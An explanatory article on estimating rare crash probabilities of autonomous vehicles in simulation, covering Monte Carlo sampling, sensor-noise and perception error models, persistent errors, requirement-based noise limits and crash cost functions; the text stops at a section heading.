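# Estimating rare failures of autonomous vehicles from sensor noise in simulation

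## How a driving system is tested with random sensor noise

Sensor-noise testing uses simulation to measure how often an autonomous vehicle fails, and how badly, when its sensors give wrong readings. Engineers place the driving software in a simulated traffic situation, add random errors to its sensor readings or perception outputs, and run the simulation to its end. They then score the run, giving it zero if nothing went wrong and a higher score for a more severe crash. They repeat this many times with new random errors to estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm to expect.

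The method belongs to a wider field called black-box safety validation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2021) defines a black box as a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Testers feed inputs to such a system and observe its outputs. Formal verification, the main alternative, can prove that a system has no failures, but it must consider every possible execution and often scales poorly to software as large as a modern driving system.

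Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding a failure and estimating its probability in black-box validation. A search for failures can stop at the first crash, but estimating the probability also means accounting for all the runs that would have ended safely, which requires a probability for every sequence of sensor errors.

### The test loop

A test starts from a scenario, the fixed traffic situation in which every run takes place. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used a highway scenario in which another vehicle cuts into the lane of an autonomous truck. Their system under test, meaning the driving software under evaluation, was a commercial truck planner. The simulator holds the true position and speed of every vehicle, and at each time step it goes through the same cycle:

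1. The simulator passes on what the truck should perceive, here the position of the nearest vehicle.
2. The test program draws a random error, called a disturbance, and adds it to that position.
3. The planner receives the altered position and returns a control action, such as braking or steering.
4. The simulator applies the action to the true state and moves all vehicles forward by one time step.

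Each run ends with a collision or when the scenario's time runs out. The noise trajectory, X, is the full sequence of disturbances in one run. It is drawn from a probability distribution called the disturbance model, p(X), which is meant to describe the real sensor or a required limit on it. Warner and colleagues drew their position errors from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation along the road was 1 m plus 2 per cent of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m. The standard deviation across the road was 0.2 m plus about 0.6 per cent of the lateral distance. They sent the disturbances to the simulation through a messaging link and did not change the planner's code.

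Disturbances can also take other forms, such as missed detections. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car following another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind it. The front car brakes abruptly, and the following car applies its emergency brakes once it detects an obstacle within 10 m. At each of 100 time steps, the detector randomly registers or misses the car ahead.

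Both set-ups are closed-loop, so a sensor error can also affect later time steps. If a vehicle appears 3 m farther away than it is, the truck may brake later, which shrinks the true gap and leaves less room to recover at the next step. A string of errors in the same direction can end in a crash even if any one of them alone might be harmless, so it makes sense to test whole noise trajectories rather than single readings.

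Testers usually assume that the scenario and the noise trajectory X together determine the outcome of a run. Innes and Ramamoorthy make this simplifying assumption. In their model only the perception output is random, and once the software has registered an obstacle, the decision to brake and the effect of braking are deterministic. Corso and colleagues also hold the system and its environment fixed, so that a simulation becomes a function from disturbances to vehicle motions. Under this assumption, an engineer can replay a crash exactly by feeding in the same X.

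Some simulations contain randomness beyond sensor noise. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, allow for randomness in vehicle motion and software decisions as well as in the sensors. If testers include these extra random draws in X, the mathematics stays the same. They can instead fix the draws with a random seed, but the resulting failure probability then holds only for those fixed values.

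### From runs to probabilities and costs

The cost of a run is a non-negative number Z = c(X), where the function c simulates the scenario under X and scores the result. *Adaptive Algorithms for Efficient Risk Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Kim, 2022) uses this setup with a deterministic c, so Z is random only because X is. Warner and colleagues scored a collision by the square of the truck's speed relative to the other vehicle at impact. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a Stanford report sponsored by the insurer Allstate, used the closing speed without squaring it.

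Testers want to know three things about Z. The failure probability is the chance that a run ends in failure. The expected cost is the average of Z over all runs. The tail of the cost describes only the worst runs, for instance by the average cost of the worst one per cent. If one planner crashes at walking pace and another at highway speed, they can have the same failure probability but very different expected costs and tails.

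All of these quantities depend on the disturbance model. If p(X) understates how often large errors occur, the estimates will be too low no matter how many runs the testers do. The quantities also refer to a single scenario. A failure probability of one in a million for a cut-in means one crash per million cut-ins of that kind. To convert this to a crash rate per mile, testers would need to know how often a truck meets such cut-ins.

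Some researchers randomise the traffic instead of the sensors. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) drew the behaviour and starting positions of the surrounding vehicles from a model fitted to recorded highway traffic. Kim's driving experiment varied the type of scene, the maximum speed and the maximum braking, with no sensor noise. The same statistical methods apply, but the probabilities have a different meaning because they average over situations.

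### A braking example

Nobody knows the true failure probability of most driving software, so it is hard to judge whether an estimate is accurate. An estimation method can be checked on a simplified braking problem, where the failure probability can be calculated exactly.

A car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes at 7 m/s². It plans to stop 5 m short, but it perceives the obstacle X metres too far away, where X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m. The figures are realistic in size, since Warner and colleagues give 7.0 m/s² as the peak braking capability of their truck and 1 m as the constant part of their noise along the road. The main simplification is that the car measures the distance only once, so the noise trajectory is a single number, whereas a real planner would measure again as it came closer.

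From a speed v, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs v²/14 metres to stop. This car starts to brake when the perceived distance equals v²/14 + 5. The true distance at that moment is X metres less, v²/14 + 5 − X, so the car stops 5 − X metres short of the obstacle whenever X is below 5. If X exceeds 5, the car reaches the obstacle with X − 5 metres of braking still to do, and its squared speed at that point is 2 × 7 × (X − 5). The initial speed drops out, provided that the car has begun to brake before the impact. With squared impact speed as the cost:

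Z = 14(X − 5) if X > 5, and Z = 0 otherwise.

For example, an error of 6 m gives a cost of 14 m²/s², which corresponds to an impact at 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h.

The failure probability is the chance that a normal variable lies more than five standard deviations above its mean:

P(X > 5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one run in 3.5 million.

For the expected cost, let φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) be the normal density. The expected cost is the integral of 14(x − 5)φ(x) from 5 to infinity. Since the integral of xφ(x) over that range equals φ(5), the result is

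E[Z] = 14 × [φ(5) − 5 × P(X > 5)].

φ(5) is 1.4867 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × P(X > 5) is 1.4333 × 10⁻⁶. These terms nearly cancel, so anyone who repeats the calculation should keep several digits. Their difference is 5.35 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying it by 14 gives an expected cost of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s².

The expected cost equals the failure probability times the cost given failure, which is the average of Z over failing runs only. Dividing 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ by 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ gives a cost given failure of about 2.6 m²/s², or an impact speed of roughly 1.6 m/s, close to walking pace. The normal density falls so steeply beyond 5 that nearly all failures lie just past the threshold, and the average failing car would have needed another 19 cm to stop.

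### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling is the simplest way to estimate these quantities without solving for them. The tester draws N independent noise trajectories from p(X) and simulates each one. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure probability, and the average of Z estimates the expected cost. The method requires no knowledge of the software's internals, works equally well for short and long noise trajectories, and can be split across any number of machines. However, it requires many runs when failures are rare.

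Let p, without an argument, stand for the failure probability. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. A score of this kind has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value:

relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

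O'Kelly and colleagues derive the same expression. The product Np is the expected number of failures, so the precision of the estimate depends on the number of observed failures and only indirectly on the number of runs. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. In the braking example, that takes 100/(2.9 × 10⁻⁷) runs, or about 350 million.

Estimating the expected cost takes even more runs, because failing runs differ in severity as well as being rare. In the braking example, the standard deviation of the cost among failing runs (2.5 m²/s²) is nearly as large as its mean. This roughly doubles the number of runs needed, to about 680 million for the same 10 per cent error.

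With too few runs, the estimates are erratic. Suppose a tester runs the braking example 350,000 times. The expected number of failures is 0.1. About nine times in ten, the tester will see no failures and estimate the probability as zero. Otherwise, the estimate will be at least ten times too high.

Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations of a commercial truck planner, which took a little over 26 hours, and found no collisions. In the same comparison, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple equation for how cars follow one another in traffic, failed in 40.1 per cent of its runs. Monte Carlo sampling is adequate for software that fails so often. For the truck planner, 2,000 runs are enough to show that failures are uncommon, but not to distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a billion. If the planner failed as rarely as the car in the braking example, the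 chance of seeing even one collision in 2,000 runs would be about one in 1,700.

The truck simulations took about 47 seconds each. The table applies that pace to several failure probabilities.

| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Time on one machine at 47 s per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.401 (Intelligent Driver Model) | 150 | 2 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 55 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 150 years |
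| 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ (braking example) | 350 million | 520 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 150,000 years |

Running simulations in parallel takes less time but costs the same. Warner and colleagues priced their cloud machine at $1.20 per hour, and at that rate 350 million runs would cost about $5.5 million for one scenario and one version of the software. Greater precision costs more, because halving the relative error takes four times as many runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that a 1 per cent relative error at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would take 10 billion simulations. Their braking scenario produced no failures in 10,000 Monte Carlo runs.

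They also describe a more extreme case, in which a detector is right 99 per cent of the time, processes 20 images per second and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle for a full second. They put the probability at 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the misses are independent, but whatever hides an obstacle in one image may well hide it in the next. The real probability could therefore be far higher, though still much too small for Monte Carlo sampling to measure.

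Testing on public roads endangers other people and produces too few serious accidents to provide enough data. O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and under some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety clearly. Any large reduction in testing effort therefore has to come from more efficient simulation, chiefly through importance sampling, which draws runs from a different distribution in which failures are common and weights the results to correct for the difference.

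## Sensor noise as a random input

Testers usually build up a disturbance model, the distribution p(X) of whole noise trajectories, one time step at a time. If x₁, x₂, … are the disturbances and s₁, s₂, … the true traffic situations at each step, then

p(X) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂, x₁) × p(x₃ | s₃, x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next error, given the current situation and the errors so far. To specify the factors, testers must decide how large the errors are, how they change with the situation (for instance, with distance to the other vehicle), and how much each error depends on earlier ones. Warner and colleagues, like Innes and Ramamoorthy, leave out the dependence on earlier errors, which simplifies the mathematics but can change the result enormously.

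O'Kelly and colleagues used random traffic as the input instead of random sensor noise. Their driving software received rendered images, so it could still make perception errors, but these resulted from the images and not from a noise distribution. They stress that a failure probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate the underlying distribution from data. This also applies to sensor noise, for which data are harder to get. A camera above a motorway can record how people drive, but recording a sensor's errors also requires an accurate record of where everything actually was.

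Worst-case analysis also perturbs the sensors, but it assumes a bound on the error instead of a distribution. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, describe controllers that guarantee safety for any measurement error up to a fixed size, and point out that this can make a vehicle overly cautious. In the braking example, where the car hits the obstacle if it misjudges the distance by more than 5 m, analysis with a bound of 4 m proves that the car never crashes. With a bound of 6 m, it shows that the car can crash, but gives the same result whether errors above 5 m occur once in a hundred approaches or once in a billion. As a compromise, some researchers compute the worst tail cost over a set of plausible distributions.

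### Where the noise enters

Testers can disturb the raw sensor readings or the positions and speeds that the perception software computes from them, or they can simply change whether the software detects an object.

*How Do We Fail?* (2022) adds noise to raw readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In recorded scans, each laser point on a chosen vehicle disappears with some probability, independently of the others. The altered scan then goes through a real object detector and a tracker, which links detections over time. A failure occurs if the tracker loses the vehicle or misplaces it by more than 2 m. The errors that reach the later stages are therefore ones that real software makes. However, recorded traffic cannot react to the car under test, so these failures are perception errors rather than crashes.

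A closed-loop test with raw readings needs a simulator that generates them. Innes and Ramamoorthy object that simulated camera images differ too much from real ones, and that rendering and processing them makes a simulation take about ten times as much computation. Raw readings also involve many more random values, since a single image or scan contains many thousands of readings, while the position and speed of another car take only a few numbers.

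For these reasons, Moss and colleagues add the noise after the perception software, to the positions and speeds it outputs. The right distribution for this noise is then hard to find. Even if the noise on the raw readings is normal, the perception software transforms it in complicated ways, so the position error may not be normal.

Position noise cannot represent an object that goes undetected, so some models make detection itself random. Applying these random misses after the tracker overestimates the danger, because it bypasses the tracker's ability to keep track of an object through short gaps in detection. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash, so it takes 14 in a row to cause one when the misses are applied before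 the tracker.

### Fitting a distribution to recorded errors

The most direct way to obtain p is to record a sensor's errors and fit a distribution to them. To do this, Moss and colleagues first ran the simulation repeatedly and recorded the true state s and the error x, the difference between the perceived and true states. They then trained a neural network to predict the distribution of x from s, so that later runs could draw errors without simulating the sensors.

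Their network is a mixture density network, which describes the error as a weighted combination of K normal distributions:

η(x, s) = Σₖ πₖ(s) N(x | μₖ(s), Σₖ(s)), with k running from 1 to K.

Here η(x, s) is the predicted density of the error x in state s, and N is the normal density with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. The weights πₖ are non-negative and add up to one. The network takes the position and speed of the car under test and the relative positions and speeds of the other road users, and outputs the weights, means and covariances. Because these depend on s, the predicted error can grow with distance. Using several components also allows distributions that a single normal density cannot describe, such as errors that are usually small but occasionally much larger.

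Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, −log η(x, s), over the recorded pairs. The loss is low when the network assigns a high density to the recorded errors.

To check the method, Moss and colleagues added normal noise with known parameters to the vehicles' positions and speeds. They then fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the result and compared the fitted and true distributions using a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When only the other vehicle's position was noisy, the divergence was 0.16, compared with 21.91 for a baseline with randomly chosen parameters. When both vehicles' positions were noisy, it was 0.01, compared with 2.38 for the baseline.

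This test was easy because a mixture of two normal distributions can reproduce a single normal distribution exactly, and random parameters are a weak baseline. The divergences are also rough estimates. Two of the ordinary, non-symmetric ones are slightly negative, which a true divergence cannot be. The test shows that the training works on simple noise, but not how well the network would fit a real sensor, and it provides little evidence about the rare, large errors that cause crashes.

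### How much a small error in p matters

The braking example shows how accurate the fit has to be. With a standard deviation of 1.0 m, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 m, the threshold of 5 m is 5/1.1 = 4.55 standard deviations away instead of five, and the failure probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 9.6 times as high. The expected cost rises by a factor of about 11 because the failures also become slightly more severe.

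An error of 1 per cent in the standard deviation of the noise changes the failure probability by almost 30 per cent. If the noise is normally distributed, estimating its standard deviation from n independent measurements gives a relative error of about 1/√(2n). A tester therefore needs about 5,000 measurements to know the standard deviation within 1 per cent, and about 34,000 to reduce the resulting error in the failure probability to 10 per cent. Successive frames from one drive resemble each other, so they count as far fewer independent measurements than there are frames.

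These figures assume that the noise is exactly normal. Suppose instead that one error in a thousand comes from a wider normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 m, perhaps because of a reflection, and that the rest have a standard deviation of 1 m as before. The overall standard deviation rises only from 1 m to 1.004 m, but the failure probability rises to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 170 times the original value. A sample of a thousand errors would contain, on average, only one from the wider distribution, and it might well be too small to stand out.

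The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, leads to a larger difference still. With the same standard deviation of 1 m, the chance of an error above 5 m is

½ × e^(−5√2) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁴,

or nearly 1,500 times the normal value. Researchers do sometimes test perception software with both kinds of noise. *V2X-DGPE* (2025) presents an object detector that combines data from several viewpoints. Its developers trained it with normal position errors, tested it with Laplace errors, and found that it still outperformed rival detectors. But detection accuracy is an average over many cases and depends little on the tails, so a detector can do well on it and still have a much higher probability of causing a crash.

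### Perception error models

A perception error model is a fitted model that predicts when and how a perception system errs. In a simulation, it replaces both the sensors and the perception software. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that takes the true surroundings W and returns the perceived surroundings W + E, where E is the error. The paper divides perception errors into missed or false detections, wrong labels (such as a cyclist labeled as a pedestrian), wrong measurements of properties such as position or size, and errors that develop over time, as when a tracker loses an object.

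A simple way to build such a model is to treat different conditions separately. *CoPEM* (2022) uses two models for each condition, one for whether the system detects an object and one for the measurement errors if it does. One pair might cover the area directly ahead of the car, where detection rates are high and errors are small.

Innes and Ramamoorthy modelled detection only. They started from YOLO-v3, a neural network that finds objects in camera images, which they had trained on KITTI, a public collection of labelled traffic images. They matched each labelled obstacle to the nearest detection and recorded whether YOLO had found it, which gave them 37,498 hits and misses. They then trained a second, much smaller network to predict the chance of a hit from a few facts about the obstacle:

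- the type of vehicle, in six categories
- whether other objects hide none, part or most of it
- its position in three dimensions
- its rotation about the vertical axis.

Innes and Ramamoorthy report 14 inputs, but the ones they list add up to 13 (six for the type, three for the degree of concealment, three for the position and one for the rotation).

The small network has three layers of 20 units each. Let d be 1 if YOLO detected the obstacle and 0 if it missed it, and let f be the predicted chance of detection. Training minimises the cross-entropy,

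−[d log f + (1 − d) log(1 − f)],

summed over all obstacles. A confident wrong prediction costs the most.

On obstacles held back from training, the network had an average cross-entropy of 0.226, compared with 0.238 for a more elaborate Bayesian network, 0.244 for a logistic regression, and 0.260 for a model that always predicted the average detection rate. If the logarithms are natural, 0.260 corresponds to an average miss rate of about 7 per cent. The network improves only modestly on this constant prediction, so much of what decides whether YOLO misses an obstacle remains unexplained. The network does better at ranking. Given one detected and one missed obstacle, it gives the detected one the higher chance of detection 77.7 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

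Estimating a failure probability requires accurate miss probabilities as well as a correct ranking of obstacles, because the crash in Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking scenario requires a long series of misses and the model multiplies their probabilities. If it predicts 2 per cent at each step when the true figure is 1 per cent, the estimate for 20 consecutive misses is too high by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Innes and Ramamoorthy state that their method relies on good calibration, meaning that YOLO misses 2 per cent of the obstacles to which the model gives a 2 per cent chance of being missed. Neither of their two scores tests this directly for the rare misses at close range that matter most.

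The paper also names two limits of the model. Because it learns only from real obstacles, it cannot produce false positives, such as a phantom obstacle that makes a car brake hard in front of following traffic. The model also leaves out time of day, weather and road reflections because KITTI has no labels for them.

A noise model that leaves out the weather can greatly underestimate the chance of repeated misses. Suppose that a detector misses half of all images in dense fog and about 0.5 per cent in clear air, and that 1 per cent of approaches take place in fog. Its average miss rate is then about 1 per cent. A model without a fog variable would put the chance of 20 consecutive misses at 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The actual chance is about 0.01 × 0.5²⁰, or 10⁻⁸, almost all of it from foggy approaches. Misses in this example are independent given the weather, but when the weather is unknown, one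 miss makes fog more likely and so raises the chance of another.

### Errors that persist

Perception errors can also persist in unchanged weather, for instance because a lorry blocks the view for several seconds. The simplest model of this is a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, in which the chance of switching at each step depends only on the current state. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier study by Piazzoni's group, describes such a chain by the long-run share of time in each state and the average time before a change, and tries average times of up to 10 seconds. A single accuracy figure gives only the share of time in each state.

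Return to the detector that misses 1 per cent of its images and causes a crash if it misses 20 in a row, or one second's worth. If each miss makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the probability that it misses 20 particular images in a row is

0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014.

With independent misses, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. The detector is right 99 per cent of the time in both cases, but the misses now come in gaps averaging ten images, or half a second. The table shows how quickly the probability grows with gap length.

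| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a gap | Probability of missing 20 given images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1.01 images | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 images | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.8 | 5 images | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 10 images | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.95 | 20 images | 3.8 × 10⁻³ |

These probabilities apply to one particular second, and a longer approach gives a gap more chances to begin. Over 100 images, or five seconds, the chance of at least one gap of 20 misses is about 1.2 per cent if each miss makes the next one 90 per cent likely.

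Recent work suggests that gaps in real sensor detection persist over time. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares two simplified models of lidar detection that detect about the same number of vehicles on average. One misses vehicles at random, while the other accounts for objects that block the sensor's view. In the second model, a car behind a lorry or bus keeps missing the vehicles ahead of it. When the detections were used to control adaptive traffic lights, these lasting gaps distorted the traffic predictions the lights relied on much more than the random gaps did. The gaps came from a model calibrated on a real lidar detector, not from direct measurements.

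*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) provides direct evidence that perception errors can last through part of a vehicle's approach to an object. It includes two drives with a real vehicle towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 mph, the perception system was at first highly confident that it saw the sign, then lost that confidence. At 25 mph, detection failed systematically. Two drives are too few to show how often such errors happen or how long they usually last.

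Position errors can persist too. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) models them in two parts. One part represents faults such as a badly mounted sensor, and the simulation draws it once per sensor and keeps it for the whole run. The other part is new for every detection. If a car averages n readings, the variance of the average is

σ²(sensor) + σ²(detection)/n.

Averaging sensor readings reduces only the error that changes from one reading to the next, so averaging more readings cannot remove the error of a sensor that points slightly the wrong way.

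Some errors fall between these two extremes and fade gradually. They are commonly modelled with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the correlation between two errors falls as e^(−t/β), where t is the time between them and β is a constant called the relaxation time. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) uses this process with β = 5 s for noise in the gap to the car in front. If a car averages ten readings taken over one second, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.32 m when the errors are independent, but only to 0.97 m when they follow this process.

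Correlation in time may not always matter. In the same study, the conditions under which noise makes smooth traffic break up into stop-and-go waves were similar with and without it. However, these waves build up from the ordinary fluctuations of many cars, whereas a crash after 20 consecutive misses depends on one unusual sequence.

Some models combine several of these errors. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, use a Markov chain to decide whether a measurement is available and add independent normal noise to it. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a bias of limited size. Piazzoni and colleagues also list two models that learn how errors in an object's position and size change over time. Both were trained on the same private dataset, so outsiders can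 hardly check whether the fitted correlations are realistic.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades the errors of several detection systems on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. Between 70 and 84 per cent of the objects that the systems missed posed no danger, judged by how hard the car would have to brake. Each system also missed several hundred objects in the most urgent category, though this number is an upper bound because the method ignores lanes and can treat an oncoming car in the next lane as a threat. Roughly 90 per cent of the missed cars with a critical score were outside the vehicle's own path. An overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the misses that lead to crashes, and a disturbance model needs to be accurate for the objects directly ahead.

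### Setting the noise at a required limit

Warner and colleagues use the largest noise that a safety requirement would allow, instead of fitting a distribution to measurements. They note that real sensor noise is complex and skewed, expensive to measure and specific to one set of hardware. Their truck tests represent this limit with normally distributed errors, which have standard deviations of σₓ = 0.02x + 1 metres along the road and σᵧ = 0.00625y + 0.2 metres across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions.

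One argument for simulating the largest errors that the sensor requirement allows is that any sensor meeting the requirement produces errors no larger than these, so a truck with that sensor should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. If this is right, the simulated failure probability is an upper bound for the truck with any such sensor, and a manufacturer can change sensors without repeating the tests.

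The limit is moderate compared with what other researchers assume. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a study of cars that share their detections by radio, uses a standard deviation of 0.01 + d/20 metres at distance d for its noisier sensors. At 10 m this is 0.51 m, well within the truck's limit of 1.2 m along the road. At 50 m it is 2.51 m, which exceeds the limit of 2 m. Such a sensor would meet the requirement only for vehicles closer than 33 m.

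The argument works in the braking example. With normal noise of mean zero, the failure probability falls steadily as the standard deviation shrinks, so a car with a better sensor is safer. A sensor with the same kind of noise but a smaller standard deviation produces the same noise trajectories with every error scaled down, so the argument extends to whole trajectories if scaling errors down never makes the outcome of a run worse.

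For many planners, a safe run plausibly stays safe when all its sensor errors are reduced by the same factor, but this is not certain. Suppose a planner treats any reading that jumps by more than 3 m as a fault and ignores it. It would discard an error of 4 m but act on an error of 2 m, so halving the errors could turn a safe run into a crash. Testers can look for such cases by replaying safe runs with all errors reduced by the same factor.

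Even for a planner that always does better with smaller errors, a limit on the standard deviation does not cover every kind of sensor error, including bias, which is a nonzero average error. Suppose the sensor in the braking example has a standard deviation of 0.9 m, within a limit of 1 m, but places the obstacle 1 m too far away on average. The car then fails if the random part of the error exceeds 4 m, or 4.44 standard deviations. The probability of this is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 15 times as high as for an unbiased sensor with a standard deviation of 1 m. The danger also depends on the direction of the bias. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a detector that places a truck too far away, which is more dangerous than placing it too near. Walia and colleagues allow for a bias that grows with distance by multiplying the true measurement by a random factor whose mean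 need not be one.

The truck tests suggest that bias matters. Warner and colleagues found that the perceived position of the other vehicle had to be biased to the left to cause a collision in their cut-in scenario. Under their disturbance model, errors to the left and right are equally likely and independent, so the chance that 20 errors in a row point left is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A sensor mounted at a slight angle could produce such a sequence on every drive, with errors well inside the limit.

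Persistent errors cause a similar problem even when they average out to zero over many drives. Suppose the car in the braking example averages four readings, and the requirement limits the standard deviation of each to 2 m. If the errors are independent and at this limit, the average has a standard deviation of 1 m, and the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ as before. If a second sensor's error has a standard deviation of only 1.5 m but stays the same for all four readings, the average also has a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and the failure probability is 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. The second sensor meets the requirement and has a smaller standard deviation per reading, but the car crashes about 1,500 times as often.

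Missed detections lie outside the limit, since noise on a position never makes a vehicle disappear. In the simulated highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car in front vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. At 20 m/s, a car travels 12 m in that time, which in the braking example would use up the 5 m margin and lead to an impact at almost 10 m/s. The study deals with deliberate attacks on the lidar, so its collision rate measures how harmful such a gap is, not how often gaps occur in normal driving.

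A requirement can cover these errors if it limits sequences as well as single readings. For the tracker that drops a vehicle after nine misses, the requirement could limit how often 14 misses in a row occur. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, bounds the rate of each dangerous sequence of errors and derives that bound from the error rates for single images. The formula for deriving the bound can vary with conditions because rain, for example, can cause several errors in a row.

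## Cost functions: turning a run into a loss

The cost Z of a run must be zero if the run ends without a failure and positive otherwise. The failure probability is then the chance that Z exceeds zero. Moss (2022) sets this condition for every choice of cost in *An Efficient Framework for Modular Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment (MAVRA)*, a talk on a Stanford framework for comparing driving systems. The talk lists several ways to meet the condition with whatever data the simulator provides.

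Moss counts only collisions as failures, but notes that testers could also count lane violations, hard braking or swerving. The cost function has to match the chosen definition of failure. In the braking scenario of Innes and Ramamoorthy, a run fails if the cars come within 2 m of each other, measured from the windscreen camera of one to the rear of the other, so a run can fail without the cars touching. If the cost were impact speed, such a run would have a cost of zero and would drop out of the failure count. Adding a fixed amount to the cost of every failure prevents this.

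### Collisions and impact speed

The simplest cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise. Monte Carlo sampling uses this cost to estimate the failure probability. It needs only a simulator that detects contact, but it treats all collisions as equally bad.

Impact speed distinguishes a bump in a car park from a motorway crash. Moss recommends it because it is never negative and because both simple and detailed simulators usually provide it. Squaring the speed has a physical basis, since kinetic energy is ½mv², so a car has four times as much energy at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s.

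Squaring the impact speed can change which of two planners ranks as worse, even though it never changes the order of two individual crashes. Suppose that, in the same number of runs, planner A crashes ten times at 5 m/s and planner B crashes three times at 15 m/s. The impact speeds add up to 50 for A and 45 for B, so A looks slightly worse. The squares add up to 250 for A and 675 for B, so B looks much worse.

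Testers also have to decide which speed to use in the cost. If a truck travelling at 25 m/s drifts sideways at 1 m/s into a car travelling at 15 m/s in the next lane, their relative speed is about 10 m/s, but the gap between them closes at only 1 m/s. The squared cost is 101 with the relative speed and 1 with the closing speed. Warner and colleagues used the relative speed for their truck. The relative speed probably exaggerates the harm of the contact itself, while the closing speed ignores the chance that the car spins into other traffic.

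### Delta-V and collision impulse

Delta-V is the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. In a simulator, Moss takes it as the difference between the speed at the moment of collision and the speed one time step later. Crash investigators use delta-V as a stand-in for the force of an impact, and it has an advantage over impact speed because it reflects the masses involved. If two bodies move on together after a collision, the first one's delta-V is

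closing speed × m₂/(m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is its own mass and m₂ the mass of the other body.

A vehicle's own delta-V is misleading when it hits a pedestrian. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 10 m/s slows by only 0.48 m/s, while the person's speed changes by 9.5 m/s. The European Commission's road-safety website says that the lighter party absorbs most of the energy in a collision, and that a heavy goods vehicle can easily weigh 20 times as much as a car. The same figures therefore apply when a 30-tonne truck hits a 1.5-tonne car, so the truck's own delta-V poorly indicates what happens to the people in the car.

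The car's delta-V can have the wrong sign if the car is accelerating when it hits a pedestrian, a problem Moss raises. If the car in the example accelerates at 3 m/s² and the simulator uses time steps of 0.2 s, the car gains 0.6 m/s during the step in which the impact removes 0.48 m/s. Its speed rises by 0.12 m/s, so a cost based on lost speed is negative, and hitting the pedestrian lowers the average cost. Testers can avoid this by computing the delta-V of the person or vehicle struck.

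Moss regards impact speed and delta-V as approximations of collision impulse, the change in momentum during the impact, and recommends using impulse where the simulator provides it, which often requires a more sophisticated physics engine. But impulse alone does not measure injury either. It is about 710 kg·m/s for the car and pedestrian and 7,500 kg·m/s for two 1,500 kg cars that meet at the same closing speed, although each car's speed changes by only 5 m/s and seat belts and a body shell protect its occupants. The cost function has to combine impulse with information about who was hit.

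### From impact speed to the chance of injury

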